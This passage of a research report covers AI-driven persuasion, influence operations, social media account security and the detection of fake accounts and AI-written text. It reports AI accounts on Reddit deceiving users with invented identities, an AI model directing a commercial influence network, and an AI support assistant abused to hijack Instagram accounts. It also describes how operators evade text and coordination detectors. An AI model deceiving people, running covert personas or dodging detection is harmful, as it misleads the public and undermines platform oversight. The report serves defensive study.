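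The researchers found no correlation between an approach's effect on people's opinions and its effect on whether they signed a petition. However, they compared only 15 sets of conditions in one experiment and eight in the other, so they could easily have missed a moderate correlation. Providing facts about the issue was among the best ways to increase support for a petition, but it was the worst of eight strategies for getting people to sign. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of all the strategies.

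A more likely explanation for the difference is that the two effects occurred in different people. Opinions shifted mostly among those who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mostly among those who already supported it. An influence operation might therefore achieve more by getting sympathisers to act than by changing opponents' minds, and an opinion survey would miss this. But signing a petition takes very little effort, and the experiments don't show whether a chatbot could change how someone votes.

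### Why a post in a feed is different

People in these experiments had agreed to take part, usually for pay, and gave the AI their attention. The median conversation in the comparison with debaters lasted 14 minutes, while someone scrolling through a feed can skip a post in a second. A post also has no room for 37 claims and can't answer the reader's objections. The 200-word message in the 2025 experiments moved people by about 7 points, but they had been asked to read it. The results are therefore probably better evidence of what AI can do with a willing listener than of what it does on social media.

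In another set of experiments, published in *Nature* in December 2025, chatbots moved voters in three countries towards the candidate they liked less, as Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reported. Nature Asia (2025) points out that these voters knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effects might not carry over to real politics. It isn't clear which way this biases the results, because a warning can make people more resistant. Knowing that they are talking to a machine seems to make little difference to how much people are persuaded. In Chen and colleagues' 2025 experiment, a chatbot that claimed to be human was no more persuasive than one that said it was AI.

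The gap between experiments and real life might narrow if people are willing to talk to chatbots about politics. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants could leave after two turns and still receive their fixed fee, but they stayed for seven on average, though they had already chosen to join a study. Using simulations, Chen and colleagues estimated in 2025 that AI persuasion costs $48 to $74 per voter, including the cost of getting people's attention, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. But they concluded that ordinary campaigning was much easier to expand, because few voters could be brought into conversations with chatbots.

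### The secret experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers avoided an artificial setting by deceiving real Reddit users. They ran AI accounts in r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Users award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. The accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

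The researchers reported a success rate of 18% for AI that tailored its comments to the user's inferred age, sex and politics, 17% for AI that did not, and about 3% for human commenters. The one-point gap between the two AI rates is consistent with the finding that personal details add little to political persuasion.

The comparison with people is less reliable. The 1,783 comments earned 137 deltas, a rate of under 8%, so the reported rates must cover only some of the comments, perhaps excluding those on posts that users had deleted. An AI judge also picked each comment from 16 drafts, while the human rate presumably includes quick, careless comments. The researchers withdrew their draft paper and decided not to publish, so reviewers never examined these choices.

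Many of the comments relied on a false identity. One account claimed to be a male survivor of sexual assault, and others claimed to be doctors, lawyers or veterans. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments and found that 43% included such a claim. They also classed 46% as targeting the other person's identity, but their examples include passing references to groups such as American tourists, so the true share is probably lower. The released comments aren't labelled with the version of the AI that wrote them, so nobody outside the team can tell whether the invented identities made the comments more persuasive.

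The AI's instructions falsely stated that the forum's users had consented. The researchers told the moderators only after the experiment had ended. They admitted breaking the forum's rule against AI comments but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but described the risks as minimal. Critics replied that the experiment had harmed the forum because its members can no longer be sure that they are arguing with people. Reddit's chief lawyer said the company was considering legal action, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

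This is the best available evidence that AI accounts can change minds on a real social network without anyone noticing. But the users had asked strangers to challenge their opinions, which is rare on social media. A delta also shows only that a user said their view had changed, not whether they still held the new view a month later.

### Could AI accounts fake a consensus?

All these experiments tested one persuader at a time. Schroeder and colleagues worry more about many accounts that seem to agree. They describe "swarms" of AI-controlled personas that have lasting identities, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's responses, and need little human supervision. No publicly reported operation clearly meets this description, though the 2025 commercial operation in which Claude decided how 100 accounts should react to posts probably comes closest.

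Schroeder and colleagues start from the claim that people judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it, and often give this more weight than evidence. This is usually sensible, because a thousand people who reached the same view separately are better evidence than one. But if one operator runs all thousand accounts, their agreement is worth no more than a single opinion, and readers can't see that. Schroeder and colleagues add that platforms have a weak incentive to remove the accounts because they earn money from engagement. They present the harms as conditional, and accept that people might respond by relying more on verified news sources or moving to smaller communities.

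Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, tested part of this argument on 1,200 people. Some saw a series of posts that repeated a false claim word for word, others saw versions that ChatGPT had reworded, and a control group saw other posts. The claims came from two real campaigns, one about the 2020 US election and one about Covid-19.

Compared with the control group, people who saw the reworded posts thought the campaign's broad story was more widely believed. Verbatim copies had no clear effect on this perception, but the difference between copied and reworded posts was too small to be reliable. Neither kind of post clearly increased belief in the claims among participants overall. The effect on perceived consensus was stronger among Republicans and among people less familiar with the subject, although the researchers had not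 planned those comparisons.

The experiment modestly supports the warning, suggesting that AI can make an opinion look more popular but not that this quickly changes what people believe. It was also a weak test of a swarm's effects, because the posts could not reply to anyone, participants saw them only briefly, and most participants had probably made up their minds about both subjects years earlier. A better test would use an unfamiliar subject and last for weeks.

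### Does demand limit misinformation?

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argue that a larger supply of misinformation will change little. False stories were already easy to make and find, yet the average internet user sees few of them. A small group of very active users, often strong partisans or people who distrust institutions, consumes most of them. These users seek out misinformation and can already find as much as they want. Other people spend most of their limited attention on mainstream sources, so they mostly won't see the additional falsehoods.

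They make a similar point about quality. Because misinformation is so rare in most people's news, they estimate that AI would have to increase its appeal 20 to 100 times as much as it increases the appeal of reliable news to change the overall balance of what people read. But that is a very demanding test of harm, because a false story that reaches a few thousand voters in a close election could matter without changing that balance.

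Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, found that AI did not have the large effects people had predicted for the 2024 elections, and that traditional sources of influence mattered more. Schroeder and colleagues cite deepfakes in that year's campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States as proof that AI-supported interference is already happening. Both claims can be true, because people can make deepfakes for a campaign without influencing its result.

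In 2023, Simon and colleagues doubted that LLMs could personalise messages well, because the models had no direct information about users. That part of their argument is now outdated, since models can infer a great deal from someone's posts. Their overall conclusion still holds, though, because personalisation barely improves political persuasion.

Their argument also depends on people choosing what they see. Recommendation systems weaken this assumption by showing users videos from accounts they have never followed, as TikTok probably did with most of the videos about Canada. But many of those videos were about a trade war that Canadians already cared about, so demand may still explain their popularity. The time viewers spent on them might otherwise have gone to something else, including other misinformation.

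Chatbots posing as people could form relationships with users and later feed them misinformation. Simon and colleagues set this possibility aside as speculative, but it is a harder problem for their argument. A persona that replies to someone directly does not have to compete for attention as a post in a feed does, and AI makes each reply very cheap to produce. The Reddit experiment showed that such replies can persuade people, at least where people want an argument. Simon and colleagues also acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from wealthy democracies with strong news media. In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) have since extended the warning about swarms to Africa.

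The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. David Rand and Christopher Summerfield helped write both the warning about swarms and the paper on the 2025 persuasion experiments. In the latter, they and their coauthors describe getting people to hold long political conversations outside a survey as a critical bottleneck.

The demand account would be weakened if ordinary users began seeing much more misinformation as AI output grew, while partisanship and distrust stayed the same. Platforms could help settle this, since they have records of what each user saw before and after AI-made content became common. The swarm account would be weakened if coordinated AI personas, tested for weeks on an unfamiliar subject, failed to change what people believed or thought others believed. The swarm account is harder to test against real cases, because its supporters can always say that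 nobody has found the most successful swarms.

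## What protects accounts and profile data?

Most account attacks exploit one of a few weaknesses, and several remedies are inexpensive and well tested. Users can apply some of these themselves, but only the platform can fix account recovery, which attackers can target when the login is well protected.

| Attack | Best protection | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Reused or guessed password | A different password for each site, plus any MFA | The user, though a platform can require MFA |
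| SIM swap | An authenticator app, passkey or security key instead of texted codes | The platform offers it and the user turns it on |
| Fake login page | A passkey or security key | The platform offers it and the user turns it on |
| False recovery request | Ownership checks that neither staff nor an AI can skip | The platform |
| Phishing message | Filters, and a login that survives a mistake | Mostly the platform |
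| Profile harvesting | Private settings, fewer posts, limits on bulk viewing | Both |

A security key is a small physical device that works much like a passkey.

### Stolen and guessed passwords

Almost any second proof of identity stops an attacker who has only a password. Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023), in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, studied Microsoft business accounts between April and September 2022 and estimated that attackers got into 1.0071% of the accounts without multifactor authentication (MFA) and 0.0079% of those with it, a 99.22% lower risk. Organisations that turn on MFA probably take other precautions too, so MFA may not explain the whole difference.

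The researchers also looked at 7,861 accounts with MFA whose leaked passwords attackers had tried to use. This is a better test because every account was under attack. MFA stopped 98.6% of the attempts. Texted codes stopped 98.3% and Microsoft's authenticator app stopped 99.0%. The researchers, who all worked for Microsoft, call texted codes 40.8% less effective, but that figure compares the failure rates, which were 1.66% for texted codes and just under 1% for the app.

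Social media accounts are more like the consumer accounts in a 2019 Google study that Meyer and colleagues cite. In that study, codes texted to the user's phone stopped every automated attack and 96% of bulk phishing, but only 76% of attacks aimed at a particular person. Both studies are old, and phishing kits that collect the code along with the password may have become more common since.

### Why a passkey defeats a fake login page

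A site that uses texted codes sends a short number to the user's phone and lets in whoever types it within a few minutes. If the user types it into a fake page, the attacker can pass it to the real site before it expires. The site can't detect this because the code doesn't record where the user typed it. X's *Account Security* notes that codes from an authenticator app can also be phished, although they are safe from SIM swaps.

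Passkeys work differently. When a user sets one up, their device creates two matching keys. It gives the public key to the site and keeps the private key, often with an encrypted copy in the user's cloud storage. At each login:

1. The site sends the device a random challenge.
2. The browser tells the device which web address is asking.
3. The user unlocks the passkey with a fingerprint, face or PIN.
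4. The device signs the challenge with the private key, and the signature is valid only for that address.
5. The site checks the signature with the public key.

Bhardwaj and Sastry (2026), in *State of Passkey Authentication in the Wild*, give the example of a passkey user who lands on g00gle.com instead of google.com. The device won't sign the login request because the address is wrong. Even a user who is fooled has no code to give away. Forwarding a challenge from the real site doesn't help the attacker, because the browser reports the fake page's address, which the page can't change. A thief who steals the site's database gets only public keys, which can't be used to log in.

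Accounts with passkeys can still be taken over. Malware can steal session tokens, and a violent partner who knows the phone's PIN can unlock the passkey. The larger gap is that most sites with passkeys also keep passwords. Facebook introduced passkeys in June 2025 but kept passwords for devices that don't support them, according to Biometric Update's *Facebook and its 3 billion users get passkeys, Microsoft deleting passwords*. Bhardwaj and Sastry searched the 100,000 most popular websites and found that those with passkeys mostly offer them alongside passwords and older forms of MFA. Attackers can therefore use a fake page to ask for the password instead.

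The published figures on passkeys mostly measure convenience. The FIDO Alliance, the industry body that promotes passkeys, reported in its *FIDO Passkey Index October 2025* (2025) that 93% of passkey logins at the participating companies succeeded, compared with 63% of logins by other methods. Some of the failed logins may have been attackers' attempts that the sites correctly blocked, so the gap probably overstates the difference for genuine users. In a later FIDO Alliance survey, 32% of large employers that had begun introducing passkeys reported fewer phishing incidents, which is encouraging but based on the employers' own impressions.

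### How many people have turned them on

Few social media users had two-factor authentication when platforms last published figures. At X, 2.6% of active users had it in the second half of 2021, as did about 4% of Facebook's monthly users that year, according to Engadget's *Facebook will force users at risk of being hacked to enable two-factor*. X's figure is especially out of date because the company stopped offering texted codes to non-paying users in March 2023.

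Surveys give much higher numbers. In the *Cyber Security Consumer Behaviour Tracker 2026* (2026), from New Zealand's government cyber security agency, the NCSC, 36% of 2FA users had it on the social media account they used most, compared with 70% for banking. Part of the gap is probably due to the survey's later date, November 2025. Platforms also count neglected accounts, while survey respondents answer about the one they use most, and some may remember it as better protected than it is.

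The most recent passkey figures come from the FIDO Alliance's *The State of Passkeys 2026* (2026), a survey of 11,000 people in ten countries who regularly logged in to online services. Of the respondents, 75% had a passkey on at least some accounts, and 49% used passkeys whenever possible or most of the time. The survey did not separate social media from shops and banks.

Persuasion can raise these numbers only so far. In the New Zealand survey, 95% of people thought it important to protect themselves online, but only 41% felt personally vulnerable. Requiring 2FA works much better. Facebook made it compulsory for some journalists, activists and political candidates, and simplified the setup. Adoption in these groups passed 90% within a month, according to Meta's *Expanding Facebook Protect To More Countries* (2021). Platforms may hesitate to require it of everyone, because more users could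 then lose their second proof.

### Why recovery is often weaker than login

Sites usually have to decide account recovery requests on less evidence than they require at login, because the user has lost some of the normal proof.

Amft, Krause and colleagues (2023), in *We've Disabled MFA for You*, tested account recovery on 71 websites. They opened accounts, turned on multi-factor authentication (MFA), and then acted as owners who had lost the second proof. They got back into 52% of the accounts, in most cases with only access to the linked email inbox. On those sites, an attacker who controls the inbox can remove MFA. But the researchers were the rightful owners, so the sites also wrongly locked them out of nearly half of the accounts. A site that refuses every such request stays secure but loses customers who can't get back in.

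Of 1,303 websites with multi-factor authentication, about a quarter gave no public information on what users should do if they lose their second factor.

Security questions, an older method, protect accounts poorly. Amft and colleagues cite a 2009 study in which people who knew the user guessed the answer 17% of the time, and 20% of users forgot their own answers within six months. Attribute inference weakens these questions further.

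Büttner and Gruschka (2024), in *Evaluating the Influence of Multi-Factor Authentication and Recovery Settings*, found that many Google and Apple users would lose their accounts if they lost one device. Users can reduce this risk by saving backup codes or registering a second device.

### Safer recovery and what it costs

After the Instagram takeovers, the first safeguard is to put ownership checks in ordinary code that an AI assistant can't override. The assistant can explain the process and pass on a request, but the code decides whether the request goes through. Paganini (2026), in *Instagram Account Hijacks Expose the Security Risks of AI-Powered Support*, argues that an assistant that can change who owns an account is part of the platform's security perimeter. This safeguard causes genuine users very little trouble if the code checks the right thing. Those who have lost both their password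 and access to their old email address will fail the check, though, and need another way to recover their accounts.

A second safeguard is to notify the old email address and phone number whenever someone asks to change them. Meta already sends text and email alerts about risky activity. An alert takes the owner a few seconds to read, but it helps only if they see it in time, the thief doesn't control the inbox, and the message offers a way to cancel the change. The owner also has to be able to tell it from phishing, which often opens with "someone is trying to access your account".

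Alerts work better if the platform waits before making the change. The waiting costs genuine users something, and it is worth imposing when

s × q × L > (1 − s) × W

Delaying account recovery gives the owner time to see an alert and cancel a thief's request, but it also makes genuine users wait. Suppose the owner has a 50% chance of cancelling in time. If one recovery request in 100 comes from a thief, a takeover has to be at least 198 times as harmful as a genuine user's wait for the delay to be worthwhile. If one in five does, it has to be only eight times as harmful. These values are invented, but they suggest that platforms should delay suspicious requests and let the rest through.

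Deciding which requests are suspicious is harder. Meta's recovery process takes account of the user's usual devices and locations, but people often need recovery because they have lost their usual device. A delay also protects a hijacker who already controls the account, giving them longer to message the owner's friends. A platform could reduce this harm by blocking posts and messages during the wait, and by letting recent changes be reversed from the old email address.

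Some owners will fail every automatic check and need a person to appeal to. Amft and colleagues read sites' help pages and found that direct contact with support was the most common recovery method, offered by 38% of the sites. But attackers can deceive staff, as they did at Twitter in 2020, so reviewers need firm rules, and few staff should have the power to restore accounts. Human review is easier for employers than for social networks. In the FIDO Alliance's 2026 survey, 89% of large organisations were confident of restoring access to an employee who lost a passkey, and 40% of the confident ones relied partly on a manager or colleague to vouch for the person. A social network doesn't know its users' managers, but it could let users choose friends in advance to vouch for them. In a small laboratory study from 2009, 17 of 19 people recovered an account this way, though some forgot whom they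 had chosen.

### Does phishing training work?

Companies spend heavily on teaching employees to spot phishing, but the best evidence suggests that they gain little from it. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 19,789 employees of a Californian hospital system. Over eight months, the employees received imitation phishing emails. Those who clicked saw one of four kinds of training page or, in the control group, an error message.

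On average, the trained groups' click rate per email was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's (about 12% against 14%). The choice of email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% clicked on a message about their Outlook password, but 31% clicked on one about holiday policy. By the end, 56% of employees had clicked at least once. The hospital's compulsory yearly course had no detectable effect, since people who had just taken it did no better than people who were overdue.

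One reason is that people completed fewer than a quarter of the training sessions, and more than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds. People who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports a much better result, a 52% fall in susceptibility within six to eight months at an organisation with more than 1,300 employees. But the whole workforce took part, so there was no untrained group for comparison, and the fall may have happened because later emails were easier to spot or because employees learned to recognise the tests. Ho and colleagues' trial is stronger evidence because it was randomised and about 15 times as large.

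Some kinds of training may still be worthwhile. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* lists an experiment on 355 university staff and students in which mindfulness training reduced susceptibility more than further lessons on rules did. Ho and colleagues also describe earlier research in which emails warning of consequences for failing a future test worked as well as training, which suggests that people mainly benefit from a reminder. All these studies took place in workplaces and universities, which can make people attend training, but nobody can make the users of a social network attend.

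### Do message filters work?

Filters protect people who never think about phishing. An LLM caught nearly all the phishing emails in the 2024 trial by Heiding and colleagues, but in real use most messages are harmless. If one message in 1,000 is phishing, a filter that catches 97% of phishing and wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages would be wrong in about 91% of its warnings. Among 100,000 messages, it would catch 97 of the 100 phishing attempts but also flag 999 harmless messages, and users would soon ignore its warnings.

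Filters can avoid some of this by checking where a link leads instead of how the message reads, since good writing doesn't help an attacker pass such a check. Meta (2026) blocked more than 10,000 web addresses that imitated the parcel services of Taiwanese convenience stores. It compared newly registered addresses with patterns typical of the imitated brands, and so identified fakes before anyone had used them on its platforms. However, the scammers kept registering new addresses as Meta blocked the old ones.

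Meta also supports Sago, a free chatbot that the company Mythos Labs built on Meta's Llama model. Users forward a suspicious message to it on WhatsApp or Messenger, and it assesses whether the message is a scam. Mythos Labs trained it on more than a million real scams from 35 countries. Because users choose what to send, false alarms are less of a nuisance than with an automatic filter. But Sago can help only people who already have doubts about a message, and a well-written scam may not raise any.

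### Keeping profile data from harvesters

A private profile stops the simplest harvesting, because software can't copy a page it can't open. In the New Zealand survey, 56% of people said they always keep their social media settings private. According to Trindade Pereira (2026) of Euronews, 46% of internet users in the European Union limited access to their profiles or shared files in 2025, five percentage points more than in 2023. Private settings don't prevent harvesting from friends' posts, from records stolen from other companies, or through a fake account the user has accepted as a follower.

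People are also posting less. Among British adults on social media, 49% now post, share or comment, a 19% drop in a year, according to MediaCat's *More Brits are wary of social media*, which reports research by the regulator Ofcom. Many have moved to posts that disappear after a day or so. These don't build up into a ten-year archive, though anyone can copy one before it disappears.

Posting slightly less does little against spear phishing, which may need only one or two facts, but it helps more against attempts to identify a pseudonymous account. Removing the few most revealing posts is probably a better use of time than posting less overall.

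Platforms can limit how many pages each account or connection may open. These limits don't protect a person an attacker has singled out, because reading one profile looks normal. They can slow bulk copying, but only if accounts are hard to get. If a platform allows each account to open 500 profiles a day, copying a million profiles in a day would take 2,000 accounts, which would cost €26 at the 2025 average price of 1.3 cents for a fake X account. Tight limits also annoy real users. In July 2023, Twitter briefly restricted unverified accounts to 600 posts a day, citing scraping, and many people could no longer read their feeds.

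### The law on scraping

American courts have mostly not treated copying public pages as hacking. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, a federal appeals court made a preliminary ruling in April 2022 that hiQ, which scraped public LinkedIn profiles, had probably not broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, because anyone may open a public page. But a judge later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and in December 2022 hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment against it.

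Contract law also gives profile data only limited protection. In January 2024, a federal judge in California ruled against Meta in its case against Bright Data, a company that sells scraped data, because Meta's terms did not forbid scraping while logged out. Harvesters who log in accept a platform's terms and so take a greater legal risk, which gives users another reason to keep their profiles private.

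The EU's GDPR requires anyone who collects personal data to have a legal basis, even if the data is public. Regulators have enforced this rule against Clearview AI, an American company that copied billions of photographs from the web to build a face search engine. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview has no office in the EU and called the Dutch decision unenforceable.

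Platforms are easier to hold liable than harvesters. In November 2022, the Irish Data Protection Commission fined Meta €265 million because the design of Facebook's contact search tools had let harvesters match phone numbers to profiles. Data on about 533 million users had appeared online, so the fine was about 50 cents per user. Two years later, in a case about the same leak, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that losing control of one's data is enough to claim compensation, and suggested about €100 for that loss alone.

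These rulings have little direct effect on anonymous criminals or foreign security services, which are unlikely to respond to a regulator. The rulings probably matter mainly because they put pressure on platforms, which have assets in Europe and decide how much data outside software can access.

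## Can fake accounts and misuse of AI models be detected?

Detectors now recognise long texts written entirely by AI almost without error, but they are much weaker on single social media posts. They do better when they judge an account by many posts, its history or its resemblance to other accounts. The company that supplied the AI model can see more than anyone else, but only while the attacker keeps using its model. An attacker who runs a few quiet accounts and switches between models may still escape notice.

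### Long texts

Iyyer gave 36,427 documents, some written by people and some by AI, to several leading models and to Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector. Pangram and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of the texts written entirely by AI. Of 9,687 English texts by people, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one. One of Iyyer's coauthors works for the company that makes Pangram, but a separate test found almost as few false alarms. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), Pangram wrongly flagged one of 5,000 scientific abstracts.

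In that second test, Pangram also labelled 26.5% to 45.2% of the abstracts that an LLM had rewritten as fully human, depending on the scientific field. The rate also varied strongly with the version of the LLM, so a detector can become less accurate when new models come out.

AI text is also harder to detect when it imitates a particular author. Epoch AI, a research group, tested Pangram and two other detectors, GPTZero and Originality.ai. According to The Decoder, the detectors missed at most 0.7% of the AI text that came from simple requests, but detection fell when the models had samples of an author's writing to copy. Originality.ai also wrongly flagged 19 of 495 human-written passages (3.8%) as AI text.

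AI-text detectors vary widely in how often they mistake human writing for AI output. All three commercial tools in a University of Chicago study kept false alarms below 1%, according to Chicago Booth, the university's business school. But BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a brief on the same study, reports that open-source detection misclassified up to 78% of human text. A flag from an AI detector is therefore weak evidence unless we know which detector was used and how it performs on that kind of writing.

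### Short posts

The documents in Iyyer's test averaged 751 words, far more than most social media posts. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) explains that many detectors add up small clues word by word, such as how predictable each word is, so they have less evidence when the text is short. In a few dozen words, random variation can easily outweigh the clues.

*Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) measured how shortening texts affects detection. At a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of human texts, the detector Fast-DetectGPT caught 72% of AI texts at full length but only 32% when the researchers cut them to 50 words. Another detector, RADAR, caught 74% of the short AI texts, up from 24% at full length, but it also wrongly flagged 61% of human texts. In *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026), Fast-DetectGPT did not reliably recognise machine-written Reddit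 comments, even though the researchers gave it only texts of at least 200 characters.

Operators can also make their posts harder to detect. For *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) generated 505,159 tweets on divisive subjects such as Brexit and abortion. Half the tweets in each test were written by people, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Who judged the tweets | Ordinary GPT-4o | GPT-4o trained further on real tweets |
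|---|---|---|
| Detector trained on that model's tweets | 99.9% | 71.6% |
| GPTZero, as sold | 94.5% | 49.4% |
| Human readers | 61.2% | 53.9% |

The further training cost at most $26. Even the 71.6% figure is optimistic, because it assumes the defender has a large sample of tweets from the attacker's private model. These models and detectors date from 2024 and 2025 and have since improved, so the exact figures are out of date. Detection probably remains difficult, because a tweet still contains few clues and an operator can still keep a model private.

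Correctly detecting AI writing may not reveal misuse. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (2026) scored 995,629 LinkedIn posts from 2025 and early 2026 and found much stronger signs of AI writing than in posts from 2012 to 2022. Many of the recent posts presumably came from real people who wanted help with their writing. Dawkins and colleagues point out that AI helps people write in a language they don't know well. If platforms treated AI writing as proof of a fake account, they would punish these users along with the operators of fake accounts.

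### Judging a whole account

Detectors can judge an account more reliably than a single post, because averaging the scores of many posts cancels out some of the errors. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026), Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues had LLMs imitate thousands of real Reddit and Telegram users in 17 languages, then trained detectors on the output. They report AUC scores, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

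One detector built by Trokhymovych and colleagues had an AUC of 0.96 on single posts from their own collection but only 0.72 on posts by the fox8 botnet, a group of Twitter accounts discovered in 2023 because they had posted ChatGPT's refusals. Averaging the scores of each account's posts raised the AUC for fox8 to 0.99, and twenty posts per account were enough for about 0.97. But fox8's operators were unusually careless and used an early model, and the researchers expect more advanced bots to be much harder to detect. In their own tests, text was harder to detect when it came from a larger model or when the model had seen examples of the user's past conversations.

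Other detectors look at what accounts do. In *TRACE-Bot*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) recorded the order in which each account posted, reposted and replied, then measured how much that sequence could be compressed. Regular sequences compress more than varied ones, so high compressibility is a useful sign of automation. Their system combined this measure with the account's profile and text, and correctly classified 98.46% of accounts in the fox8 dataset and 97.50% in a simulated one.

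It may even be possible to detect fake accounts without analysing their text. Katyal (2026), in *Account-history features for social bot detection*, compared two detectors on 2,432 Twitter accounts. One used only account details, such as age, follower counts and how much of the profile the user had filled in, and scored an AUC of 0.977. The other used only the text of the biography and one post, and scored 0.830. Katyal then altered the bots' tweets to look more human, which lowered the text detector's score from 0.842 to 0.785 on a held-out test set. This had almost no effect on the first detector, which doesn't use the text.

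These results probably overstate how useful account history is for detecting bots. Of the genuine accounts in Katyal's data, 46% had a verified badge, compared with 1% of the bots, so the detector may have partly learned to tell prominent people from bots. An ordinary person who joined last month would look much more like a bot. Operators can also buy or hijack old accounts, which have real histories. Katyal suggests looking for a sudden change in behaviour instead, which would suit both hijacked accounts and sold ones, like the YouTube channels that took on new identities.

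*Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) argues that the high scores detectors commonly get on public datasets overstate their real performance. Researchers often test whether a detector can tell bots from randomly chosen users, which is easier than telling them from people who post just as often. A fairer test would also train the detector on data from a past election and try it on a current one, because bot operators keep changing their methods.

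### How many flags are right?

How likely a flagged account is to be fake depends on how common fake accounts are, as well as on the detector. For the same reason, most of a good phishing filter's warnings can be wrong. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a detector checks a million accounts, catching 90% of fakes and wrongly flagging 2% of genuine users.

| | If 5% are fake | If 1% are fake |
|---|---|---|
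| Fake accounts | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Fakes flagged | 45,000 | 9,000 |
| Genuine users flagged | 19,000 | 19,800 |
| All flags | 64,000 | 28,800 |
| Share of flags that are right | 70% | 31% |

When fakes are rarer, a detector catches fewer of them but wrongly flags about as many genuine users. If 1% of accounts are fake, a platform that suspended every flagged account would suspend more than two genuine users for each fake. Catching every fake instead of 90% of them would raise the share of correct flags only from 31% to 34%, while cutting the share of genuine users flagged from 2% to 0.2% would raise it to 82%. For a platform with few fakes, reducing false alarms therefore matters much more than catching the last few fakes.

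A second check helps if it relies on different evidence. If the platform ran another test with the same error rates on all 28,800 flagged accounts, and the two tests' errors were independent, 8,496 accounts would remain flagged and 95% of them would be fake. Real tests make some of the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller, but it is still a good reason to combine evidence from text and account behaviour.

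The same problem distorts estimates of how much AI text exists. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimated that about one in four web pages contained AI-generated text in August 2026, after correcting for the detector's error rates and the make-up of the sample. Without those corrections, the estimates were substantially higher for the years before commercial LLMs, when there was almost no AI text.

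Trokhymovych and colleagues say their models should not be used to ban accounts automatically, and that a person should review any punishment. If the evidence against an account is weak, a platform can take a milder step than a ban, such as asking the user to confirm a phone number.

### Coordination between accounts

An operation usually needs several accounts to push the same message, and running them separately takes work. The accounts may therefore share links, post at the same moments or have been created at about the same time, like the French advertising agency's fake commenters. These signs can remain even when an LLM makes every post read as if a person wrote it, because the LLM doesn't change how the operator runs the accounts.

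Careful operators can remove many of the signs that detectors look for. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, planted AI-written campaigns about invented events among up to 195 real Telegram channels, so they knew which channels belonged to each campaign. A detector that looked for identical text found copied messages perfectly, but did no better than chance once the AI reworded each one. Detectors that looked for shared links and matching posting times also worked until the campaign dropped the links and spread out its posts.

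Comparing the meaning of posts worked better. Software that represents similar statements by similar numbers, whatever their language, separated every busy campaign from the real channels with an AUC of 1.00, even when half the campaign's channels wrote in Russian and half in English. It failed in practice on campaigns that posted less and made vaguer claims. Although the AUC for these campaigns was still 0.87 to 0.94, at most one of the ten channels ranked most suspicious belonged to the campaign. The others were real channels that resembled one another.

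The false alarms also fell unevenly across political groups. At the setting needed to catch 80% of one quiet campaign, the detector wrongly flagged 27% of channels aligned with Iran and its allies, 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the Israeli ones. These rates are rough because some groups were very small, with only eight Israeli channels. The rates probably differed because some outlets relay the same news agencies and so sound alike. A platform that tuned its detector to catch quiet campaigns could mainly punish communities whose outlets share sources.

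Similar behaviour doesn't prove deception, since fans and activists coordinate too. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) makes this distinction. A single sign of coordination is especially weak evidence. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) looked for agents secretly under common control on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Of 27,270 agents, 3,734 (13.7%) showed at least one sign, such as duplicate posts or matching hours of activity, but only 20 showed three or more.

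Detection may become harder as ordinary users write more with AI. Antonakaki and Ioannidis also built a simulated Telegram in which an LLM wrote all the channels' posts. The simulated channels resembled one another about 40 times as much as the real ones did, and every detector failed. Some simulated channels also adopted the campaign's message after seeing it, which made them look like members of the campaign. The simulation exaggerates the likely effect because it used a single model, while real users have more varied tools and habits.

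Platforms have better evidence than these researchers did, because they can see when accounts share devices, internet connections or phone numbers. Rewording a post doesn't change any of these. Outsiders can't see this information, so they can't check how well platforms use it.

### What AI companies can do

An AI company sees an operator's requests, including plans and drafts that never appear online. It can therefore use its records to detect an operation that looks normal from outside. OpenAI, for example, learned of the campaign against Sanae Takaichi because someone asked ChatGPT to help plan it.

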